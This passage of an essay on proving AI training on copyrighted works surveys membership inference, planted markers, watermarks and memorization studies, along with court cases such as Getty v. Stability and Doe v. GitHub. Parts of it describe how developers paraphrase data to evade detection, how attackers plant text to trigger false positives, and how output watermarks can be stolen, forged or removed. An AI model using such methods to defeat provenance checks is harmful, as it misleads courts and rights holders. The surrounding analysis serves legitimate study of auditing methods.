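A third option is to compare the published work with unpublished drafts. Drafts are usually less polished, but Zhang and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that people write online about the published version and not about the drafts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles that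 use the name.

Zhang and colleagues want a test with a low false positive rate, perhaps 1%. A civil court doesn't need that much certainty, and a likelihood ratio of 2 can be enough if the other evidence is good. The objection still matters under this lower standard, because a claimant who cannot measure the false positive rate cannot show that her ratio is 2.

### Similar, rewritten and planted text

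The ratio can be very far from what the expert believes. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagined an auditor presenting a positive result to a judge or jury, and the accused company discrediting it by running the same test on items very similar to the one in question.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how near-duplicates affect membership inference on news stories, which newspapers often reprint with small changes. They took 200 articles that had near-duplicates and 100 that had none, and trained 128 versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of them. They set LiRA's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% when neither the article nor any near-duplicate was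 in the training data. When the training data contained a near-duplicate but not the article itself, the test still flagged 99.7% of the articles. The likelihood ratio of a positive result fell from about 62 to about 1, so a positive result was worthless as evidence that the developer had used that exact article.

The researchers deleted articles that were at least 80% alike and retrained, but the less similar articles that remained still produced false positive rates above 90%, with a threshold meant to give 5%. Paraphrases that shared little wording raised the rate only to 10%.

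The problem may be less serious for a copyright claimant than these figures suggest. If the near-duplicate is a fan's copy of Whelan's lyrics, a positive result correctly indicates that the developer used her words. Liu and colleagues detected families of similar texts with an AUC of 0.98 and conclude that the tests can show exposure to such a family. The problem is serious when someone else owns the shared words or nobody does. For example, a newspaper's article may resemble the agency report it was based on. A model trained only on the judicial opinions behind the *Ross* headnotes could easily have looked as if it had trained on the headnotes.

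Tests can also miss works that a developer did use. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) considered a developer that rewrites its training data to avoid detection. Their software uses other language models to write several paraphrases of each prose section, then keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model extra training on either the originals or the paraphrases, and ran nine tests using the original text.

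The best test compared the model with a reference model. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 20% of the research papers used in training when the model had trained on the originals, and 7.7% when it had trained on paraphrases. When names, numbers, dates and document structure were removed as well, it identified 1.3%, little better than guessing. The paraphrases did not make the model worse at answering questions about the material. Paraphrasing reduced detection less when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, and the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8.

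That experiment favored detection, because the model saw each text three times late in training. Paraphrasing also may not help a developer in court, because the developer has to copy a novel before having it paraphrased, and its records may show the copying.

Outsiders can interfere with the result too. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) describes a disgruntled author who plants text online that is not close enough to her novel to count as a copy under any agreed definition. An honest developer collects it, and the test then flags the novel as training data. To write this text, the attacker starts with a close variant of the novel and alters it until it no longer counts as similar but still has the same effect on the test. In the reverse attack, replacing a single training item was enough to make a test miss text that was in the training data. Under attack,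 several common tests did much worse than guessing. The paper also proves that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to such planting.

Their trials used fine-tuning, a short later stage of training on a small dataset, so they don't show how easily someone could do this to a model trained on trillions of words. Nobody appears to have tried it in a lawsuit. A defendant could still raise the possibility, particularly if the claimant controls websites that the developer scraped.

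### An experiment with a known answer

Banaei and colleagues built the missing comparison group themselves. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data, the order of the data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of the 1-billion-parameter model, replacing about 0.1% of the tokens with documents of their own. They had matched these documents in 7,814 pairs by type, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document of each pair to include. The institute's own model had the same training apart from the replaced text, so it shows what the researchers' model would have been like without the documents.

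Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of those pairs, the inserted document's predictability rose more than its partner's, so a single exposure clearly leaves a trace on average. For individual documents, the trace was usually too weak to use. The table shows the share of members that several tests detected at a 1% false positive rate, and how strong the evidence from a positive result would be by the arithmetic above.

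| Test | Members caught | Likelihood ratio | Probability from even odds | Probability from one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result without a reference model | 1.6% | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| Comparison with the institute's model | 3.8% | 3.8 | 79% | 30% |
| The same, adjusted for the noise in each document | 8.8% | 8.8 | 90% | 49% |
| Simple comparison, research papers inserted four times | 41% | 41 | 98% | 82% |
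| Simple comparison, research papers inserted eight times | 79% | 79 | 99% | 90% |

Repetition makes the most difference. A hit song whose lyrics appear on hundreds of websites should be much easier to detect than "Tin Boats", unless the developer removed the duplicates. The figures for repeated papers are rough because there were only about a hundred pairs at each level, and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold.

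Detection also varied with the kind of text. With a separate threshold for each kind, the simple comparison caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. After further training turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

All of these results are close to the best case for the tests, because no claimant would have a model identical to the defendant's except for whether it was trained on her work. The study also covers only one small model at one late stage of its training, and the results may differ for larger models.

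The experiment also shows how an expert could go wrong without noticing. Research papers that were never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on other research papers. That gain was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. An expert who compared a claimant's paper with unrelated text would mostly be measuring how much the model had trained on that type of writing.

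False accusations can be limited statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that can be added to existing tests and guarantees a limit on the expected share of accusations that are wrong. Banaei and colleagues tried an older procedure with the same aim and set the limit at 5%. It identified no members with the simple comparison, even when half of the candidates were members, and about 54 of 4,832 with the noise adjustment. The limit therefore protects developers but leaves nearly every claimant without a result. Banaei and colleagues also note that their own version still depends on having suitable non-members.

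### Testing a whole collection

The case for membership inference is stronger when a claimant owns many works, because weak signals from each work can be combined. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time with a 5% false positive rate. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a 50% prior probability of training to 94%. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, which is a more realistic resource, the test needed 87 pairs, still far fewer than the number of works a newspaper or large publisher has.

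The claimant still needs comparable works that the developer did not use, and adding more works doesn't correct a bad comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 research papers that they had never inserted into the training data. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the comparison set. The expert cuts the claimant's works into snippets, trains a small language model on half of them, and uses it to write new endings for the other half. The defendant's model may have been trained on the real endings but cannot have been trained on the artificial ones. Because artificial text is recognizable, the expert trains two classifiers to tell the real endings from the artificial ones. One uses only the text, and the other also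 uses how well the defendant's model predicted it. If the second does significantly better, the difference should come from the defendant's model having been trained on the real endings.

This partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because it corrects for differences in style. It doesn't obviously answer their Harry Potter example, since a model trained only on the fan pages would also score the real endings as more familiar than the artificial ones.

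The method has also done badly in an independent trial. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three collection-level tests on 25 models, using collections of at most a few thousand texts. The tests were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. In the part of the study with known training data, ordinary dataset inference with a genuine comparison set was right in 28 of 32 cases. The version with artificial endings was right in 12, apparently because 2,000 documents were too few to train a model to write convincing endings. The third test checks whether showing the model other items from the collection improves its predictions, as it normally does with unfamiliar material. This test flagged every collection as training data, including those the model had not trained on.

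Ordinary dataset inference also produced false positives when the comparison set came from a slightly different source. So the best of the three methods depends on a closely matched comparison set, which is what claimants find hardest to supply.

A positive result for a collection shows that a developer used the collection, or a good part of it, but not which individual works it used. Such a result could not replace the news publishers' missing search results in the OpenAI case, but it could help persuade a judge that a search of the datasets is justified.

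The cleanest way to answer the objection is to randomize before publication, as the OLMo 2 experiment did with coin flips. A publisher could add a randomly chosen string to each article and later check whether the model assigns a higher probability to that string than to others that could have been chosen. Zhang and colleagues accept this design because the unused strings are a valid comparison group. The method can't be used for works already published without such a string, including Whelan's 2019 song.

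In discovery, a court might also order a developer to provide some of what the tests lack, such as token probabilities, earlier versions of a model or a list of works it never collected. But a developer that can provide all this usually still has the training data, and searching that data is simpler. Membership inference would be most useful where a developer has deleted a dataset but kept models from before and after training on it.

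### In court

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have relied on membership inference to find that a work was in a model's training data, though some scholars think courts should use such tests. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) suggests that judges could infer copying from similar outputs and evidence of access, with membership inference supplying the evidence of access when documents don't. The developer would then have to show that its training decisions did not contribute substantially to memorization. Using a test as evidence of access is more modest than using it alone to prove training, and it fits the US rules on indirect evidence. A judge would still have to decide how much weight a positive result deserves, and the paper says that courts need to consider the quality of the statistics.

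For image models, *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) calls it unrealistic to use the tests in copyright suits. It gives two reasons: the tests proved unreliable even at identifying training images, and a yes-or-no answer about training can't show substantial similarity. The second reason is true, but a reliable test would still help to prove copying in fact.

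In the Mosaic litigation, the parties dispute a different kind of test, in which a witness asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized the authors' works. The defendants want to exclude him, arguing that he merely repeated ChatGPT's answers (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The authors replied in August that he easily qualifies as an expert and that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him (Mealey's, *Expert's LLM-As-Judge Methodology Easily Surpasses Admissibility Bar*, 2026).

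## Can watermarks and planted markers prove use?

A random string hidden in a work before publication gives the work's owner the valid comparison group that membership inference usually lacks. Researchers often call the string a watermark, but people also use that word for a photo agency's logo and for the hidden signal that some AI companies add to their models' outputs. The three kinds of mark help to prove different things.

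| Mark | Who adds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark, such as an agency's logo | The owner, on published copies | If the logo appears in outputs, the model trained on marked pictures and retained the logo | Which pictures it trained on, and whether it retained any of them |
| Planted marker | The owner, before the developer collects the work | The marked text was in the training data | Whether any output derives from the work |
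| Output watermark | The AI company, as the model generates | Which system made the output | Which training items influenced it |

### The planted-marker test

The owner has a computer generate 1,000 random strings. She picks one at random, publishes it inside her work and keeps the other 999 secret. After a developer releases a model, an expert measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Some strings are easier to predict than others, but this doesn't bias the test because each string was equally likely to be picked.

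The false positive rate is therefore known in advance, without any information about the developer's data or training method. An unseen string has a 0.1% chance of ranking first. Suppose the published string ranks first 40% of the time when a model has trained on the marked work. The likelihood ratio for a first-place rank is then 400. If the other evidence puts the probability of training at 10%, a first-place rank raises it to about 98%. A lower rank can still help, because an unseen string has only a 5% chance of ranking 50th or better.

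These figures hold only if the owner followed the procedure. She should deposit the full list with a third party before publication, so that the defendant cannot accuse her of choosing the winning string afterwards. She also has to disclose every test she ran. A newspaper that puts a separate marker in each of 2,000 articles should expect about two of them to rank first by chance.

A first-place ranking shows that the model trained on the marker, but not necessarily on the work. If the owner also posted the marker elsewhere, or someone quoted it in an article about the test, the developer could have collected it there.

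Publishers used planted errors to catch copiers long before generative AI. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a telephone company had put four fictitious listings in its directory, and they turned up in a rival's. This proved copying in fact, but the US Supreme Court still ruled for the rival because an alphabetical list of names and numbers lacked the originality that copyright requires. The lyrics website Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red handed" in Morse code, then found the pattern in lyrics that Google displayed. Genius also lost, because it did not own the copyright in the lyrics and the courts held that copyright law displaced its contract claim.

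A marker can also show that an AI product retrieved a text. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping companies. Reddit alleged that it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's product repeated its contents within hours. If Reddit's account is right, the post is evidence that Perplexity fetched the text, but not evidence about training, because developers don't train a new model that quickly.

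### How often a marker has to appear

The planted-marker test rarely gives a false positive, but it can easily miss actual use, because a model trained on a string only once usually retains too little of it to measure. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for hashes that had occurred naturally in its training data. Hashes are long, random-looking codes that programmers publish to identify files. The test detected them reliably if they occurred at least 90 times. Wei, Wang and Jia also found that a larger dataset weakened a marker's signal and a larger model strengthened it.

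Smaller models need far more repetition. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues put invented passages into books and had a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on them. Medium-length passages that appeared 100 times left no detectable trace. Passages of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, well above guessing but not enough to settle a dispute about one book. Repeating a passage 1,000 times would spoil a printed novel, but a website can hide the repeated text in a page's code, where readers won't see it.

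A handful of exposures was often enough in the OLMo 2 experiment, but Banaei and colleagues inserted whole papers, which give a model much more to learn from than a short string. Two of their other findings should apply to markers. The effect on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32, and it faded as training continued. Documents that the model saw in roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21% of their measured peak effect by the end. A marker on a page that the model saw early may therefore be harder to find.

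Repeating a marker creates another problem, because developers routinely delete repeated text before training. A common method removes any run of 50 or more tokens that also appears elsewhere in the dataset, which would delete most copies of a 100-token marker. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested changing a few tokens in each copy. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and copies with four tokens replaced gave 0.87. An owner can space out the replacements so that no unchanged run is long enough for the software to match. That result comes from fine-tuning, where the model sees much less other material, so detection after full training would probably be harder.

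Random strings are also easy to spot, so a developer that filters out gibberish will remove them. One that standardizes characters will erase markers made from lookalike letters or apostrophes. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes inventing a person or thing and describing it in ordinary prose. The owner can later ask a chatbot questions about the invention, so she doesn't need token probabilities. But she has to publish falsehoods, which a news publisher could hardly accept.

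A better option for an owner with many documents is the method in *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), which uses a language model to write several differently worded versions of each document. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private, and an expert later compares the suspect model's loss on the public and private versions across the whole collection. The method detected test collections that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. Deleting duplicates doesn't defeat the method, because every document is different. The method suits product descriptions or exam questions better than novels and songs, because novelists and songwriters won't want software to choose their words.

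A marker added to a work already in circulation, such as "Tin Boats", can help only with future models. If Whelan adds one to the lyrics page on her website now, she may be able to show that a later model trained on that page, but she will learn nothing about the version of Songmill that produced the clip. If a fan retypes the lyrics, that copy won't contain the marker.

### Watermarks that the AI company adds

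An output watermark changes how a model picks its next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a scheme in which software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary randomly into "green" and "red" tokens. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. The probability of finding 130 or more by chance is less than 1 in 50,000.

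The count shows which system wrote the passage, but not which sources it drew on, because the software uses the key to choose the green tokens in the same way whatever the model trained on. If the clip has Songmill's watermark, Whelan can use that to answer a suggestion that the listener recorded it himself. But Songmill would have added the same watermark if the listener had uploaded her recording and asked for a close imitation.

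Even the identity of the system that produced an output is open to challenge, because watermarks can be forged or removed. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) learned enough about several schemes' rules to do both, only by querying the models. Their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, for less than $50. A missing watermark is weak evidence both because it may have been removed and because many systems never add one.

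Output watermarks can prove training only when a second model is trained on the watermarked model's outputs. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favors. When the second model's weights were public, the researchers could detect this preference with a false positive probability below 1 in 100,000, even if only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

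That could help with what Mukherjee and Chang call copyright laundering, because the watermark would connect the new model to the old one. A novelist would still have to prove that the old model was trained on her book. She would also need help from the company that holds the watermark key, which may be the company she is suing.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images puts its name or its iStock brand name across the preview pictures on its websites. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with distorted copies of those marks. A picture with "Getty Images" written across it is not plausibly a coincidence, so the marks were strong evidence that the model had trained on Getty's previews. They were weak evidence about any particular photograph, because the model had trained on a huge number of pictures with the same logo, and that repetition can fix a logo in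 the weights even if the model has not memorized any of the individual pictures.

Getty did not need its watermarks to prove training, since Stability AI accepted that at least some of Getty's pictures were in the training data. But UK copyright law covers acts done in the UK, and Getty had no evidence that Stability had trained the model there, so it dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025. It also dropped its copyright claim over the outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The High Court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures infringes UK copyright. A Munich court has since shown more willingness to judge training that took place in the United States, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report from a journalists' union.

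One of the two main claims left for Mrs Justice Joanna Smith to decide in November 2025 was that the marks in the outputs infringed Getty's trademarks. Getty had to show that real users in the UK had generated marked pictures, but much of its evidence came from tests run for the lawsuit. Some of the test prompts were captions copied word for word from Getty's website. Stability argued that Getty had contrived the results and that ordinary users don't write prompts like that.

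The judge asked, for each version of the model, whether at least one UK user was likely to have produced a mark in ordinary use. She found this likely for the version 1 and version 2 models. She found no evidence of any such user for the later XL and 1.6 models, so that part of the claim failed. Getty's test outputs showed what a model could produce, but the prompts were too artificial for the outputs to be evidence of what people had actually seen.

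The judge then compared individual pictures with the registered trademarks, because the marks often came out garbled. Getty succeeded on iStock marks from version 1 models that people used through Stability's own services, and on a Getty Images mark from a version 2 model. It failed to prove that the marks had damaged or exploited the reputation of its brands. The judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope", and said it was impossible to know how many marked pictures users had generated.

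Stability had also argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the marks came from the training data, which users don't control. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, presents this as liability that providers cannot shift to users. That is a fair description of the principle, but Mills doesn't indicate how few pictures the ruling covered.

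Getty's other claim was that the model's weights were an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the UK by making the model available there. UK law prohibits importing an "article" that is an infringing copy. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable file could qualify. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have involved copying its pictures. The judge rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy and that the finished model had never stored Getty's pictures, even though they had altered its weights during training.

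To prove this claim, Getty needed to show that the model had retained photographs, but the visible marks showed only that it had retained a logo. Lemley and Cooper contrast the decision with the Munich ruling on song lyrics, which reached the opposite result a week later on evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics.

Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, written in the week of the 2026 hearing, reports that Getty was asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for copyright infringement in the UK. If Getty wins, other developers could also infringe by supplying models in the UK that they trained abroad. The appeal does not cover training in the UK, because Getty had already abandoned that claim.

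### Missing copyright notices

Getty sued over marks that appeared in outputs, but other owners have sued because their names and notices were missing. They rely on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that protects "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or the terms of a license. Bersh (2026) explains in *Beyond Infringement* that Congress wanted internet users to know the terms attached to a work. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of loss, so a claim over millions of files could be enormous.

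The claimant has to prove that the defendant intentionally removed or altered the copyright management information, or distributed copies knowing that someone had done so. She must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide infringement. This is a separate causal question from whether the model trained on her work, and it needs its own evidence.

*Doe v. GitHub* tested whether a matching output could supply that evidence. The plaintiffs are programmers who published code on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing software, under licenses that let others reuse the code if they kept the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI trained Copilot, a tool that writes code on request, on all the site's public code. The complaint included examples in which Copilot had reproduced the plaintiffs' code "essentially verbatim" without the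 notices.

The trial judge dismissed the claim because the outputs were not identical to the originals. In September 2024, he allowed an immediate appeal on whether the law requires identical copies (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*).

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on September 16, 2026. It held that the programmers had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without the notices. But it also held that Copilot does not remove notices from existing copies. On the programmers' own account, Copilot creates "new works that never contained that information". A claimant has to allege facts showing that someone removed the notice from a copy, not just that a similar work lacks one.

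A near-verbatim output can thus be good evidence of copying in fact but still fail to support a claim over a missing notice. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes, however, that the court left open the use of similarity as circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA, a technology trade association, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had both filed briefs supporting the defendants. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, the foundation's writer Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling for refusing to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

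The ruling leaves open what the court called the "input" theory, under which the removal happens earlier, when a developer prepares its training data. Software that extracts the main text from a web page often discards the header and footer, which usually contain the byline and copyright notice. The judges declined to consider this theory because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

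An input claim is easier to prove, since a developer's cleaning scripts and before-and-after versions of its files can show exactly what it deleted. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York let the Intercept, a news site, pursue such a claim against OpenAI. But the intent requirement is a serious obstacle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found that the training was fair use and soon afterward rejected the authors' notice claim. He reasoned that if the training did not infringe, Meta could not have removed the notices to help or hide an infringement. On that view, a finding of fair use defeats the notice claim. A California judge has also dismissed a 3D artist's suit accusing Meta of removing notices from art used in training, but gave the artist a chance to fix the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

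Courts also disagree about standing. In 2024, another New York judge dismissed a notice claim by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI because she saw no concrete injury. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had scheduled argument in that case for March 2026.

Defendants began citing *Doe v. GitHub* at once. Music publishers suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs have included a notice claim in their case. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the judge about the ruling the day after it came out. Whelan would face the same argument in California. The clip doesn't credit her, but she would need evidence that Songmill's maker removed her name from a copy of the lyrics. She would look for that evidence in the software that prepared the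 training data.

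## What does an output that matches a work prove?

Before discovery, a matching output is often the only evidence a claimant has. Whelan has one clip, whose chorus shares 28 of her 32 words. She wants to infer that because Songmill produced her words, it must have retained them, and therefore must have trained on them.

That reasoning works only if the match would be very unlikely otherwise. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to show this. An expert compares the probability the model assigns to the claimant's passage with the probabilities it assigns to comparable passages it cannot have trained on. If the claimant's passage scores well above the others, the model's general skill at predicting text doesn't explain the difference. The model probably memorized the passage, or something very close to it, from its training data.

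### Extraction as a probability

In the standard test, an expert takes 100 tokens of a work, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Older studies had the model pick its most probable token at every step, so each passage got a yes or a no. Most products pick tokens partly by chance, and newer studies measure how often the model would produce the passage. That is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

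P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, and each later p is the probability of the next correct token given everything before it. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage appears in about 61% of draws. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.5%. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, so at 0.9 per token, an even chance requires roughly 134 draws.

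An expert with access to the token probabilities can run the passage through the model once and get the probabilities of all 50 tokens, without sampling any outputs. With a chatbot that returns only text, she has to repeat the prompt and count how often the passage appears.

### What makes a match strong

**Length.** Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested how the length of a match affects its value as evidence of training, using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after it ended. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore predictable text, and a 10-token match has a likelihood ratio of only about 4. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74%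 and 0.04%, a ratio of about 18. This ratio is too low, because the one "unseen" passage that the model reproduced was in fact in the training data.

Some long passages are so undistinctive that a model can easily complete them without having seen them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a list of dates in December, a heading that repeats itself and the terms of the first US presidents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and looked for training passages that the model could complete exactly. Many of the passages it found were software licenses and other boilerplate.

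Some researchers conclude from such results that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen passages often had near-copies in the training data, and that the conclusion is too strong in any case. A model can continue a list of dates without having memorized it, but it is much less likely to reproduce a paragraph of a novel that way, because many other continuations would be natural. Claimants therefore get stronger evidence by testing passages that someone who hadn't read the work couldn't guess.

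**The prompt.** At one extreme, a user pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The researchers did this with a chatbot version of OLMo 2, using 3,000 passages it had trained on and 3,000 it had not, and the model repeated both sets equally well. A less obvious case is a published method that searches for an artificial prompt, shorter than the target text, that makes the model output that text. With Llama 2, the method found a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the developer finished training the model. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, although the model may well have.

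The Brunson test lets courts test the toothpick argument, that a precise enough prompt can get any text out of anything. If the prompt alone produces the match, the same procedure will also succeed on text that the model cannot know. Whelan's clip is strong evidence that the prompt did not supply the match, if the listener is telling the truth, because his request contained none of her words, whereas the researchers gave their models the first 50 tokens of the real text.

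Repeated tries make a chance match more likely, but this matters much more for short matches than for long ones. If a phrase the model never trained on has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each try, 10,000 tries have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. For 50 tokens of original prose, the chance is far smaller. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on recent books it had not trained on, the most predictable passage in each book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²¹, the passage would be likely to appear only after nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second.

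A claimant who gets a model to output 50 tokens of distinctive prose from her work on the ten-thousandth try has still shown memorization. But needing that many tries also shows that ordinary users would rarely see the passage, which may hurt her on other issues.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Copyright claims are about particular works, but most early research reported averages over random samples of training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of individual books. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers are known to have used. They chose half of the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including books by the authors suing Meta.

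For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They then calculated how much of each book the extracted passages covered.

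To check for false positives, they ran the procedure on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these books, the most probable passage had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

The table compares the first *Harry Potter* book with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books. Each figure is the share of a book covered by passages that the model would produce with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%.

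| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% | *Harry Potter*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages when given only the opening words. It had memorized much less of most books, including *Sandman Slim*. Others fell in between. The model had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while a DeepSeek model of similar size had memorized about 4% of it and an Alibaba model about 6%. Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones.

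These results weaken the usual arguments of both sides. An AI company can truthfully say that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but the model has memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A group of authors cannot prove that the model memorized their own books by showing that it memorized *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions, in which a court decides many owners' claims together, are therefore a poor fit for claims about memorization.

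The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. In the 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four books by comparing the book with a newer one by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, they used a later novel in the same series, with its quotations of Edgar Allan Poe removed. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but effectively none of the fourth book.

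This method's weakness is its lack of a measured false positive rate. The threshold is the highest score in one other book, and a different book might have set it higher. But the result doesn't depend much on the threshold. When the researchers raised it 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed. Membership inference usually has to detect a small difference between seen and unseen text, so a slightly unsuitable comparison group can make the result unreliable. With heavily memorized text, the difference is large enough to detect even with an imperfect comparison. If Whelan obtained Songmill's token probabilities, she could compare those for "Tin Boats" with those for songs she released after its training ended.

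Much of the text the model retained would almost never appear in its outputs. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and someone could realistically obtain it.

### Near-verbatim copies

Tests that require an exact match miss passages in which the model changes a comma or a spelling. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of producing one passage exactly, and probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two slightly different versions. Together, these mean the model would reproduce the passage exactly or nearly exactly at least 35.8% of the time. The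 older yes-or-no test would have recorded a failure because the most probable version was inexact.

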